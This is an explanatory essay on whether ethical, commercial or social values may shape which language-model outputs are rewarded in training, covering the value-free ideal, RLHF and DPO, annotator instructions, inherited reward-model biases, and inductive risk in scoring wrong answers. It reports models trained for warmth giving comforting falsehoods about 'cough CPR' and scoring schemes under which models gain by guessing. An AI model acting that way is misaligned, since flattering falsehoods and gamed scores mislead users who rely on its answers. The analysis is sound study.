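# Whether non-epistemic values may shape which AI outputs are rewarded in training

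## What are non-epistemic values, and how can they enter AI training?

A non-epistemic value is an ethical, social, political or commercial commitment that is not itself a sign of truth. Examples include kindness, fairness, patriotism and a company's wish to keep its customers. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where it contrasts with epistemic values, which are standards that people take to indicate truth or knowledge, such as predictive accuracy and consistency. Philosophers have long debated whether non-epistemic values may influence what scientists accept as true. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, traces the case for allowing this influence back to William James in 1896.

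The same question now arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers mark some answers as better than others, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones more often. An answer can be preferred because it is accurate, but also because it is polite, cautious or pleasing to the customer. A user cannot easily tell which of these reasons explains the answer they receive.

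### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists predictive accuracy, scope, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with other accepted theories among the epistemic values. They count as epistemic because, on the usual view, a theory that has them is more likely to be true. Non-epistemic values include justice, equality, pleasure and the conservation of nature. Caring about equality, for example, does not make a claim about rainfall any more likely to be true.

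Epistemic values still call for judgement. A researcher fitting a curve to measurements can choose a complicated function that passes close to every point or a simple one that misses several. Further measurements don't settle how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Philosophers mostly regard such judgements as harmless, because accuracy and simplicity are both meant to help researchers reach the truth.

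Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Helen Longino has argued that simplicity and consistency carry political assumptions of their own. Daniel Steel proposed a cleaner test, on which a value is epistemic if it promotes the acquisition of true beliefs. But Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, points out that researchers may not know whether a value passes this test until they know which beliefs are true. AI training has borderline cases too. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that people who judge answers to scientific questions may prefer short and simple ones, and that a model can come to give simplified, misleading answers as a result. Brevity is hard to classify because it can either help a reader grasp the truth or hide it. Many other values are easier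 to classify. Comfort, for example, is non-epistemic, because nobody thinks that the comfort an answer gives is evidence that the answer is correct.

### The value-free ideal

The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should not influence how scientific claims are justified. Elliott quotes the standard wording, from the philosopher Heather Douglas: the judgements by which scientists evaluate and accept results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

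Scientific inquiry has roughly four stages, a division that goes back to Max Weber: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis on that evidence, and spreading and applying the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the value-free ideal only to gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. A ministry may therefore fund heart research because heart disease kills many people, and doctors may use the findings as their consciences direct. Ethics may also limit the methods, since most defenders of the ideal agree that researchers must not harm their subjects. But the ideal forbids treating the hope that a drug works as a reason to believe that it does. In its strict form, it also forbids accepting weaker proof because the disease is terrible.

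The value-free ideal is a norm, not a claim about how scientists behave. Brown explains that its defenders readily admit that ambition and politics influence researchers, but hold that researchers should not count such things among their reasons for accepting a claim. A person may think full value-freedom is unattainable and still think it worth striving for. Brown opposes the ideal and reports a near consensus against it among philosophers who specialise in the subject, though new defences keep appearing.

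### How a model learns from preferred outputs

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed a model a very large body of human-written text and adjust the model until it predicts well which words come next. The resulting model produces fluent text, but according to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, it tends to reproduce whatever patterns its data contain, including harmful and biased ones.

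Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators, whom the developer pays to compare or score outputs, mark which answer is better by some criterion. If several annotators judge the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts. The winning answer is called the preferred output.

These comparisons serve as training data for a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to any answer, including answers no annotator has seen. Training pushes its scores for preferred answers above those for rejected ones. In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model from straying too far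 from the reference model, the language model as it was before this stage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of several variants, uses the same comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Instead, training directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, call this "implicit" reward modelling, because the difference between the trained model and its starting point can serve as a score. The annotators' judgements matter just as much in DPO, but there is no separate reward model to inspect.

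Constitutional AI replaces much of the human comparison of answers with feedback from a model. As Dung describes it in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles written by people, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then picks which of several answers best fits the principles, and developers use its picks to train a reward model in the usual way. Much of the influence over the result thus passes from annotators to whoever drafts the principles, and some of it to the model that interprets them.

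Rewards can also come from an automatic check. A program compares the final answer in a mathematical solution with the known answer, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward if the output passes. This leaves the least room for kindness or politics to influence the verdict, although somebody still has to decide which tasks to check and what counts as a pass. Automatic checks also work only for some questions. A program can compare a medical answer with an answer key, but there is no answer key for how to speak to someone who is afraid.

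### Where developers make choices

Values can enter training before anyone compares two answers. A developer has to choose which prompts to collect, and kindness matters much more in answering medical worries than in answering algebra problems. Choosing prompts resembles a scientist's choice of topic, which the value-free ideal permits. The choice of which answers to compare matters too. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how training changes the stances models take on questions such as immigration, reports that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets often express nearly identical values. If both answers take the same side on immigration, picking one teaches the model little about which side to take, even if the annotator has strong views.

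Annotators also need instructions, and small differences in wording change what they are judging. In Coyne's examples, annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to apply the firm's own view, while those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" have to estimate public opinion. Annotators asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all are invited to decide for themselves. Some developers give very little direction. Dung notes that the AI company Anthropic, in one of the best-known early papers on RLHF (2022), deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and relied on the crowdworkers' own understanding of the words.

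It therefore matters who the annotators are. A developer can hire experts, a cross-section of the public, or whoever is cheap and available. González Barman and colleagues argue that a homogeneous group will tilt a model towards its own expectations, and they cite research that seems to link political imbalance in models to the demographic make-up of the evaluators. They are cautious about this link, and the evaluators' influence is hard to separate from other differences between models. Selection also continues after hiring. Many developers test annotators against "gold" labels, which are answers the designers have supplied in advance, and annotators who keep disagreeing with the designers may lose the job.

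Non-epistemic values can also enter when developers aggregate annotators' judgements. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and seven prefer the first. The developer can apply majority rule and record a win for the first answer, or record that 70 per cent preferred it. If the question is factual, the three dissenters may be mistaken. But if the question is whether a joke is demeaning, and the three belong to the group the joke is about, majority rule discards the judgements the developer most needs.

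Most developers want answers to have several qualities, so they must decide how much weight to give each. Suppose annotators score each answer out of ten for accuracy and for comfort. A blunt, correct answer gets 10 and 3, while a soothing, mostly wrong one gets 2 and 9. With equal weights the correct answer wins by 13 to 11, but if comfort counts double the wrong one wins by 20 to 16, even if nobody who set the weights intended to reward falsehood. Real schemes are seldom this explicit, and an annotator who gives one overall verdict weighs the qualities mentally.

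The least visible choice is which pretrained model to build on. An earlier study tested two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom". Christian and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, then tested ten leading reward models on 54 variants of such questions. The models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized and was already present in the pretrained models, before any preference training.

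The team then trained its own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more reduced the gap substantially for this pair, but in an exploratory test it did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen.

These are one-word answers to questions that have no correct answer, so the experiments show that models inherit leanings, but not that the leanings distort any statement of fact. Calling the leanings values is also a little odd. Elliott distinguishes values as beliefs about what is desirable from values as mere causes that influence a decision, and Llama's preference for "Freedom" is plainly a cause. Perhaps nobody at Meta weighed freedom against love. Still, a developer who builds on Llama inherits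 the leaning, even if nobody has noticed it.

### A frightened user and three possible answers

The example used from here on is a frightened person who asks a chatbot whether coughing hard can stop a heart attack. The idea has circulated on social media for years as "cough CPR". *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)* (Armas, 2025), an article from the American Heart Association's news service, reports that no evidence supports recommending it. A heart attack is a blockage of blood flow to the heart. CPR is for cardiac arrest, when the heart has stopped beating and the person cannot cough. Someone who may be having a heart attack should call an ambulance, then sit down and rest.

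Now suppose two answers are both accurate. The blunt one reads, "No. Coughing does not stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance now and sit down until it comes." The gentle one reads, "That sounds frightening. Coughing does not stop a heart attack, so please call an ambulance now and sit down until it comes." An annotator told to prefer the kinder answer will choose the gentle one. Both answers make the same claim about coughing and give the same advice, so the annotator's choice affects only how the model speaks. Even a strict defender of the value-free ideal has little to object to, because kindness was not treated as evidence for the claim.

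An annotator might instead compare the blunt answer with a comforting but false one: "Try not to worry. A few hard coughs can keep your heart going until you feel better." The same instruction can now be read in two ways. If kindness means caring about what happens to the person, the blunt answer is kinder, because someone who trusts in coughing may delay calling for help. If it means soothing the person's fear, the false answer is kinder, and an annotator who chooses it for that reason has let a value decide what the model presents as true.

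Many annotators would not notice that they had done so. An annotator who does not know the facts about coughing may believe that the cold answer and the warm one differ only in tone. The mistake stays in the data, because an ordinary comparison records which answer the annotator preferred but not why. A reward model trained on many such comparisons may give high scores to reassurance in general, unless annotators preferred accurate answers to comforting false ones in enough of them.

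The example is plausible. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) includes a sample reply about coughing from a model trained for warmth: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". In the *Nature* article of the same name, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of friendliness, sociability and trustworthiness. A false answer can meet that definition. They trained their models to imitate warm answers and did not use a reward, so the reply shows that training for warmth can produce this kind of falsehood, but not how often a reward for kindness would. Developers do want warmth. The article cites OpenAI's aim of making its models "empathetic" and "engaging".

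A value can also set the evidential threshold, meaning how probable a claim must be before a model asserts it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether a model should say flatly that coughing does not stop a heart attack. The review that Armas cites, made for the American Heart Association's 2023 guidelines, found no research on cough CPR at all, which is weaker evidence against it than a trial in which it failed. According to the American Heart Association's *Cough CPR*, a conscious person with a sudden abnormal heart rhythm may even be able to stay conscious for a few seconds by coughing forcefully, until treatment arrives. Still, a user who called an ambulance would lose little if the flat denial were mistaken, whereas a mistaken recommendation to cough could kill someone. The developer might therefore accept the denial on the present evidence and require far stronger evidence before letting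 the model recommend coughing. Concern for the user would then set the threshold without counting as evidence about coughing either way.

Someone has to choose the prompts, the annotators and the pretrained model, so can a developer keep non-epistemic values out of the reward at all? If not, which ways of letting them in are legitimate? The same instruction to be kind can lead to rewarding a gentler sentence or a dangerous falsehood. And since people disagree about what kindness requires, whose values should count?

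## Does an ideal meant for scientists apply to training a model?

Philosophers framed the value-free ideal for people who test hypotheses and publish the results. An annotator comparing two replies about coughing does neither. Whether the ideal should guide the annotator, or the developer who writes the annotator's instructions, depends on the reasons for it, which may apply to a toxicologist but not to a company training a chatbot.

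### The case for keeping values out

Defenders of the ideal want to protect science against wishful thinking. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, bias and replicability*, argues that epistemic values lead towards the truth systematically, while other values do so only by accident. A hypothesis that favours equality may well be truer than the stereotype it replaces, but another such hypothesis may be false, and a researcher who does not yet know the answer cannot tell which is which.

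*Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga 2023) gives two historical examples. In the Soviet Union, Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics in favour of the older theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, because he thought the older theory fitted Soviet principles better. This was disastrous for Soviet genetics and agricultural biology. Until the 1970s, the mostly male researchers who studied primates misread females' social hierarchies and reproductive strategies.

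Brown contests both examples. He blames the Soviet disaster less on values than on Stalin's repression of dissent. On primates, he cites feminist philosophers who think the field improved by replacing male-centred values with egalitarian ones, not by giving up values. These replies show that values need not ruin inquiry, but they don't remove the worry. Lysenko did treat a theory's fit with socialism as a reason to accept it, and the repression then stopped others from correcting him.

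Another argument for the ideal, made by the philosopher Gregor Betz and discussed by Brown, is that value-laden science is incompatible with liberal democracy. Citizens and their representatives are supposed to choose society's goals, while experts report the facts that bear on them. If a toxicologist's personal tolerance for risk has shaped the finding that a pesticide is safe, a government that relies on the finding adopts that tolerance without knowing it. Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, makes a similar point about anyone who takes expert advice. When the expert names the goal that the advice serves, users can check whether they share it; otherwise, they may act against their own interests.

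Some critics doubt that the ideal can provide this protection. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that the ideal is self-defeating because, in almost any dispute, somebody can build a reasonable technical case for another method or explanation. A party with money and connections can therefore nearly always find a credentialed expert to argue its side, and banning values from the discussion would do little to keep political interests out. Brown adds that some values, such as those of the majority or those on which democracy rests, may have a proper place in democratic decisions. The democratic argument is therefore strongest against values that are hidden or that few people share.

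Public trust is a third consideration. In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, Bright (2017) interprets the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois as holding that science must uphold the ideal to keep the public's trust and to ensure that the people best placed to use scientific information can do so. Whether the public trusts science more when it seems value-free is an empirical question. Menon and Stegenga admit that the answer may depend on the society, and Brown cites a 2022 study by Hicks and Lobato as grounds for doubt.

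### Values and the replication crisis

Sikorski's main argument is about method. He imagines two scientists who test a new medical product for harmful side effects and get the same inconclusive data. One grew up in a town with high unemployment, wants the jobs the product would bring, and demands strong evidence before calling it harmful. The other has a family history of serious illness and accepts weaker evidence. The first reports that the product is safe and the second that it is dangerous.

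Heather Douglas, the ideal's best-known critic, allows researchers to consider the consequences of a mistake when they decide how much evidence to require. Sikorski argues that, on Douglas's view, neither scientist has done anything wrong. Yet the data were the same, so their life histories determined the conclusion.

He connects this freedom with the replication crisis, in which many published results have not reappeared when researchers repeated the experiments. One project repeated a hundred psychology experiments, and only 36 per cent of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result. Sikorski argues that values contribute heavily to the crisis by motivating choices that a study's design leaves open, though he does not claim they are its sole or primary cause. For example, industry-funded studies of the chemical Bisphenol A tended to use a strain of rat that is less susceptible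 to it. None of these studies found that it caused cancer, whereas 90 per cent of government-funded studies did. Some researchers also practise optional stopping, which means checking the results as the data come in and ending the experiment once the hoped-for correlation appears. This produces more false positives. Sikorski thinks that anyone who lets values settle how much evidence is enough will struggle to explain what is wrong with optional stopping.

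Robert Hudson, another defender of the ideal, makes a related argument. Brown reports that Douglas and Kevin Elliott replied by accusing him of confusing "value-laden" with "biased". The distinction helps with optional stopping, because a researcher who stops early in order to publish is not weighing harm to patients, and a rule that fixes the evidential threshold in advance would end the practice without banning values. It does not help with the two scientists, who could both fix their thresholds in advance and still disagree. Their disagreement would do less damage if both published their thresholds, since readers could then see that the data agree.

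Developers have similar freedom. A team that hopes to announce a safer model could try several sets of annotator instructions and report only the one that gave the best safety score. The team would not have falsified anything, but another team might well fail to reproduce the improvement.

### Pursuing an ideal nobody can reach

Sikorski rejects the inference that an ideal imposes no duty if it can't be achieved. A developer might make this inference about value-free training. Probably no jury has ever been perfectly impartial, yet impartiality remains a valid ideal, and a less biased jury is better than a more biased one. Sikorski also describes a man who has promised to collect his spouse from the airport and whose car breaks down on the way. The man can sensibly say that he ought to be there in five minutes, although he can't be. The jury comparison is more useful for developers because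 it shows that partial progress can be worth having.

Menon and Stegenga go further. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a completely value-free science would be undesirable, but still hold that scientists should "act as if science should be value-free". They measure progress by counting bifurcation points, which are places in a chain of reasoning where two sets of values that people actually hold would lead from the same evidence to incompatible conclusions. Differences in wording or emphasis do not count. Researchers can remove some of these points by randomly assigning patients to treatments, hiding from assessors who received which treatment, or gathering evidence until both sides agree.

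Pursuing the ideal has drawbacks. Better evidence takes money and time, a decisive trial may be unethical, and a finding with too many qualifications may be useless to anyone who has to act. Brown objects that researchers need non-epistemic values to judge when these drawbacks are too great, so the process is never free of them. Menon and Stegenga anticipate this difficulty and defend the ideal only for the step from the available evidence to a conclusion. That narrows their claim considerably but makes it easier to apply to training.

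In the coughing example, annotators reach a bifurcation point when their values divide them over the blunt answer and the comforting false one, but not when they disagree over the gentle and blunt answers. A developer could remove many bifurcation points of this kind by having somebody check the facts first, then asking annotators to judge kindness only among the accurate answers. The annotators' values would still shape the model's manner.

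### Product design or testimony?

Whether the ideal applies to training at all remains open. On one view, ranking outputs is product design. An annotator who prefers the gentle answer makes no claim about coughing and adds no finding to the medical literature. The company is deciding how its product should behave, as a carmaker decides how firm the seats should be. On this view, a company that rewards soothing falsehoods may be cruel or negligent without breaking any norm of science.

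A rival position starts from the user. People often take a model's factual answers as testimony, believing what they are told without checking it themselves. The frightened person who asks about coughing wants to know whether it works, and what the annotator meant by marking an answer as preferred makes no difference to that person. Designers of informative products also have to respect the facts. A map publisher, for example, may choose the colours but may not move a river to please customers. The norm would bind the developer and would cover only answers that users can reasonably take as factual, which would exclude a bedtime story.

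OpenAI's early instructions to annotators fit the second position better than the first. González Barman and colleagues describe how the company hired about forty contractors to judge the outputs of InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The contractors had to consider whether outputs were truthful, helpful and harmless. A truthful output would not, for instance, state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. OpenAI at first told the contractors to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. One company's instructions cannot establish which norm ought to apply, but these make it hard for OpenAI to maintain that accuracy was never part of the product.

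The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Product design is a good description of the choice between a blunt accurate answer and a gentle accurate one, but not of the choice between an accurate answer and a false one, because the user will rely on whichever answer the model gives. The appeal to testimony supports a rule against presenting falsehoods as true to comfort the user. It doesn't establish the whole value-free ideal, because it does not yet show that developers must ignore the harm a mistake would do when they decide how much evidence a model needs before it asserts something.

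Some critics would reject the comparison with testimony because they hold that language models reproduce statistical patterns in text rather than track truth. They have called the models "stochastic parrots" and "bullshit generators". González Barman and colleagues accept this description but reject the conclusion that it is pointless to ask whether values distort what a model presents as true. They treat RLHF as an "epistemic design principle". Developers use it to make a model's answers resemble those of a knowledgeable person, so it is reasonable to examine the method by the standards that apply to knowledge. They also say that insights from the philosophy of science do not correspond directly to issues in AI.

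Their answer justifies studying RLHF in this way, but a norm of accuracy needs firmer support, because a training method could make answers seem more knowledgeable by making the false ones more convincing. Users' reliance on the answers is a better reason for the norm. A printed railway timetable has no knowledge of trains, yet passengers plan their journeys by it, and a publisher who changed the listed departures to more convenient times would wrong them. People who prepare a source of information and know that others will rely on it have this duty whether or not the source itself knows anything.

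If reliance is what matters, some reasons for the ideal apply to training better than others. The danger of wishful thinking applies directly, since a false reassurance is no safer when an annotator prefers it than when a scientist does. The democratic worry also applies, because a developer's unstated values can shape what users believe before they make their own choices. The appeal to trust is weaker. Menon and Stegenga themselves say trust in science is not worth having if it rests on a false picture of how scientists work, and trust in a chatbot is likewise worth protecting only where its answers deserve it.

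### Mixed claims in alignment research

The dispute over product design does not arise when developers publish findings about their methods, because those findings are scientific claims like any others. Dung writes about alignment research, specifically experiments on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He argues that this research is strongly value-laden, meaning that values influence it more than they influence many other sciences.

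He argues in part that the field depends on mixed claims, a term he takes from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Alexandrova studied research on well-being, where a claim about what makes people's lives go better depends on what a good life is. "This method makes models less harmful" is also a mixed claim. Nobody can test it without deciding what counts as harm, and two researchers with different ideas of harm may read the same outputs and reach opposite conclusions.

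Such disagreements can also affect general conclusions about training. Dung imagines someone who thinks that users often underrate how helpful long, nuanced answers are, because these answers are rewarding but take time and concentration to read. If that person is right, a model trained on users' ratings may be less helpful than it appears, and researchers may be wrong to conclude that RLHF easily makes models helpful.

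Dung also argues that errors in alignment research matter a great deal to society. Companies consider whether a system seems aligned when deciding whether to release it, and regulators may impose stricter rules on kinds of model that researchers find hard to align. The field is young and has no settled methods, so some errors are unavoidable. Declaring a dangerous system safe may often do more harm than the opposite mistake. Dung does not apply this argument to all AI research. A study of a very simple, well-understood system may carry little risk, and many projects on image recognition need no mixed terms.

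High stakes give a researcher a reason to consider values when deciding how much evidence to require. Values enter a mixed claim differently, because the value judgement is part of what the claim means and more evidence will not remove it. "Training made this model kinder" is a mixed claim, so researchers may need a value judgement to describe what training did to a model, even if the model's medical answers, such as "coughing does not stop a heart attack", contain none.

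Defenders of value-neutral research can reply that technical alignment takes a goal as given and investigates how to reach it, while the choice of goal belongs to ethics. The findings are then conditional: *if* harmlessness means what these crowdworkers judged harmless, this method makes models more harmless. Somebody who rejects the crowdworkers' idea of harm can still accept that conditional claim. Schurz defends a general version of this approach, in which scientists take an end from the people who will use the research and report that, if they accept that end, they should accept a certain means and its side effects. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly suggests that scientific advisers identify social values as separate premises without committing to them.

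Dung answers that alignment researchers do not usually write this way. He found no abstract among the experimental papers he discusses that explicitly called an assumption ethical or normative, or presented the paper's conclusions as depending on one. His main example is the Anthropic paper that left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. The paper acknowledges that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to determine which behaviour is preferable, but treats the crowdworkers' judgements as sufficient for exploring technical alignment. It then reports that training in specialised skills need not make a model less aligned, without saying that this conclusion depends on whose idea of alignment was used.

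Dung admits that this answer is about current practice. If researchers did state their value assumptions and make their claims conditional on them, mixed claims might show only that values had influenced the choice of topic, which the value-free ideal permits. He also concedes that only a comprehensive review could show how often researchers leave the condition out. Specialists may already understand "harmless" in such a paper to mean "rated harmless by these people", as a defender of the ideal might point out, but a regulator who reads that a method makes models safer could easily miss the condition. Dung wants authors to identify their ethical assumptions in the abstract and the results, and to mention reasonable alternatives.

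Conditional claims are less useful to someone training a model. A researcher can publish one finding for each idea of harm and let readers choose among them, but a developer still has to decide which idea, or which mixture of several, to base the reward on.

### When the model is a research instrument

When scientists use machine-learning models for research, it is much harder to argue that scientific norms don't apply. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, sets moral values aside and considers whether such a model's objective matches what the researchers want to achieve. He distinguishes epistemically final values, which are candidate aims of science such as truth, knowledge and understanding, from epistemically instrumental values, such as predictive accuracy and simplicity, which help researchers reach those aims. Which final value has priority depends on the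 research. A search for new phenomena aims at knowledge, while other projects aim at understanding. The epistemic alignment problem is how to match the model's objective to the final value that has priority.

Boge looks for the objective mainly in the loss function, which measures how far a model is from what its developers want. Training tries to minimize this loss. Misalignment can occur at two levels. At level one, researchers knowingly neglect the final value and train the model for an instrumental one.

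His example is AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists want to know which forces determine a protein's folded shape, how the protein folds so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2 solves only the last of these. The main term in its loss function measures the average distance between the atoms in the predicted structure and those in the real one. No term requires the model to represent the mechanism of folding. If research on folding aims mainly to understand that mechanism, the developers consciously trained the model for something else.

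This does not trouble Boge much. AlphaFold2 has still produced knowledge of protein structures, and predicting them can be a research aim in its own right. The model may even have learned something about the mechanism. In a 2022 experiment, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it decoy structures, each with a single amino acid sequence so that it could not compare related proteins as it usually does. Its confidence was closely related to how near the decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that the model had learned an energy function, which would give biologists a clue about the mechanism, although extracting it could be very difficult.

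At level two, researchers do not realise that the objective is wrong. Particle physicists hoped to find signs of unknown physics with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. If a network trained on familiar images reconstructs a new image badly, the new image may show something unusual. Early results were promising. Then Finke and colleagues (2021) swapped the two sets of images, so that the former anomalies became the familiar images, and the network could no longer detect the anomalies. The original anomalies had generally been more complex than the familiar images, and the loss function had encouraged the network to concentrate on bright pixels, so its apparent success did not show that it could recognise new physics. Boge thinks this is the level to worry about, because researchers can follow a false lead for a long time before discovering the mistake.

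No political or commercial value caused the physicists' problem, so a developer who removed kindness from a reward would still have to check that the remaining objective favoured accurate answers. Boge does not discuss chatbots, but developers can make both kinds of mistake with them. They may knowingly give up some accuracy for warmth, or believe that annotators are choosing accurate answers when the annotators are choosing reassuring ones. The unnoticed mistake is harder to correct, as it was in physics. Boge's relaxed view of conscious trade-offs is less convincing for chatbots. Biologists know AlphaFold2 does not explain how proteins fold, and they can look for the explanation elsewhere. A frightened person asking a chatbot about a heart attack does not know the developer has traded accuracy for warmth, and may not have time to consult anyone else.

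## Can a model be trained to answer without judging which errors are worse?

Even if a developer has experts check every fact and rewards only accurate answers, no model knows the answer to every question, so the developer must also decide what the model should do when it is unsure. Answering more often leads to more mistakes, but staying silent more often withholds answers that would have been right. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about whether anyone can strike this balance without judging how bad the mistakes would be.

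### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner used it to argue against the value-free ideal. Other critics had pointed out that values guide the choice of topics and that scientists are only human. Rudner thought these objections too weak, because a defender of the ideal can accept them. He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would need ethics. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, sets out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

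1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists have to make ethical judgements in order to do science.

Rudner argued that how much evidence we need before accepting a hypothesis is "a function of the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". One of his examples was the first test of an atomic bomb. The physicists first had to accept that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and requiring only the usual amount of evidence for that would have been absurd.

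Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 with a less dramatic case, summarised in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025). Toxicologists testing whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in animals have to choose a significance level, which determines how easily a chance difference can pass for a real one. A lax level produces more false alarms, leaving industry to pay for needless regulation, while a strict level misses more real effects, which harms public health. With a fixed number of animals, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Douglas concludes that the toxicologists should consider how much each outcome matters. In 2009 Douglas added that values belong here only in an indirect role, helping to decide how much evidence is enough without counting as evidence themselves.

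### The penalty for a wrong answer

The same problem arises in designing a reward. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and loses λ points for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is a number that the developer chooses. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p).

Saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so answering is better only when this quantity is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) > λ, and therefore

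p > λ/(1 + λ).

The fraction on the right is the model's evidential threshold. With λ = 1 the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with λ = 9 only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. With λ = 0 it should always answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above it. If the target is t, the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 for 0.9. This is the same rule as the one above, but it starts with the threshold and derives the penalty from it.

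They made the proposal because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess can then gain a point but not lose one, so a model that always guesses outscores a model that knows just as much but says when it doesn't know. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The proposal is about tests, but developers want their models to do well on tests and can use the same scoring as a reward in training.

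Setting λ to zero is still a judgment about which errors are worse, because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than an admission of ignorance. That judgment may be acceptable in a quiz, but it is hardly acceptable in advice about heart attacks.

Silence can also do harm, which the simple scheme ignores. Dressel's more general formula includes the value of four outcomes: stating a truth, stating a falsehood, missing a truth and avoiding a falsehood. If a model loses m points for staying silent when its answer would have been right, the threshold falls to λ/(1 + λ + m). With λ = 9 and m = 5, it is 0.6 instead of 0.9. A model that is 70 per cent sure that someone's symptoms call for an ambulance should then say so, whereas under the simple scheme it would stay silent.

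### An example with a thousand questions

A hypothetical model faces 1,000 questions and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Its confidence is 95 per cent on 500 questions, 70 per cent on 300, and 40 per cent on the remaining 200. The last three columns of the table give each policy's total score under three different penalties.

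| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything (best for λ = 0) | 765 | 235 | 0 | 765 | 530 | −1,350 |
| Answer above 0.5 (best for λ = 1) | 685 | 115 | 200 | 685 | 570 | −350 |
| Answer above 0.9 (best for λ = 9) | 475 | 25 | 500 | 475 | 450 | 250 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Each policy scores highest only under the penalty it was designed for, so no policy is best until someone chooses a penalty. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 90 mistakes but loses 210 right answers. The change is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than 2⅓ times as much harm as a right answer does good. Better calibration can't help with that judgement, because the model is already perfectly calibrated in this example.

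A single penalty for all 1,000 questions is also crude. If 50 are about heart attacks and the rest about football, a mistake about football should probably get a smaller penalty. Even two wrong answers to the same question can call for different penalties, as with wrongly recommending coughing and wrongly dismissing it.

### What else could fix the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm that mistakes are likely to do. They consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, so they accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. This is reasonable for a test, since an examiner can try several thresholds and see whether the model adjusts. It is much less reasonable for a product. A developer could avoid thinking about harm by picking a penalty at random,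 but the users would suffer just as many mistakes.

Even choosing a penalty of 1, which may look neutral because it gives right and wrong answers the same weight, means assuming that one mistake does exactly as much harm as one right answer does good. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) also includes the effort of checking answers in what the penalty should represent. Checking a piece of trivia takes almost no time, while checking a formal proof can take hours. This effort is a practical consideration and perhaps not a moral one, but it isn't evidence that an answer is true either. Commercial motives can also influence the penalty, since a company that wants its chatbot to seem knowledgeable has a reason to keep it low, and a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to raise it.

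Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, argues that epistemic values alone can't settle which errors are worse. Wanting to believe truths and wanting to avoid falsehoods are both epistemic motives, but epistemology does not determine how to weigh one against the other. People weigh them differently for different subjects, depending on what they care about.

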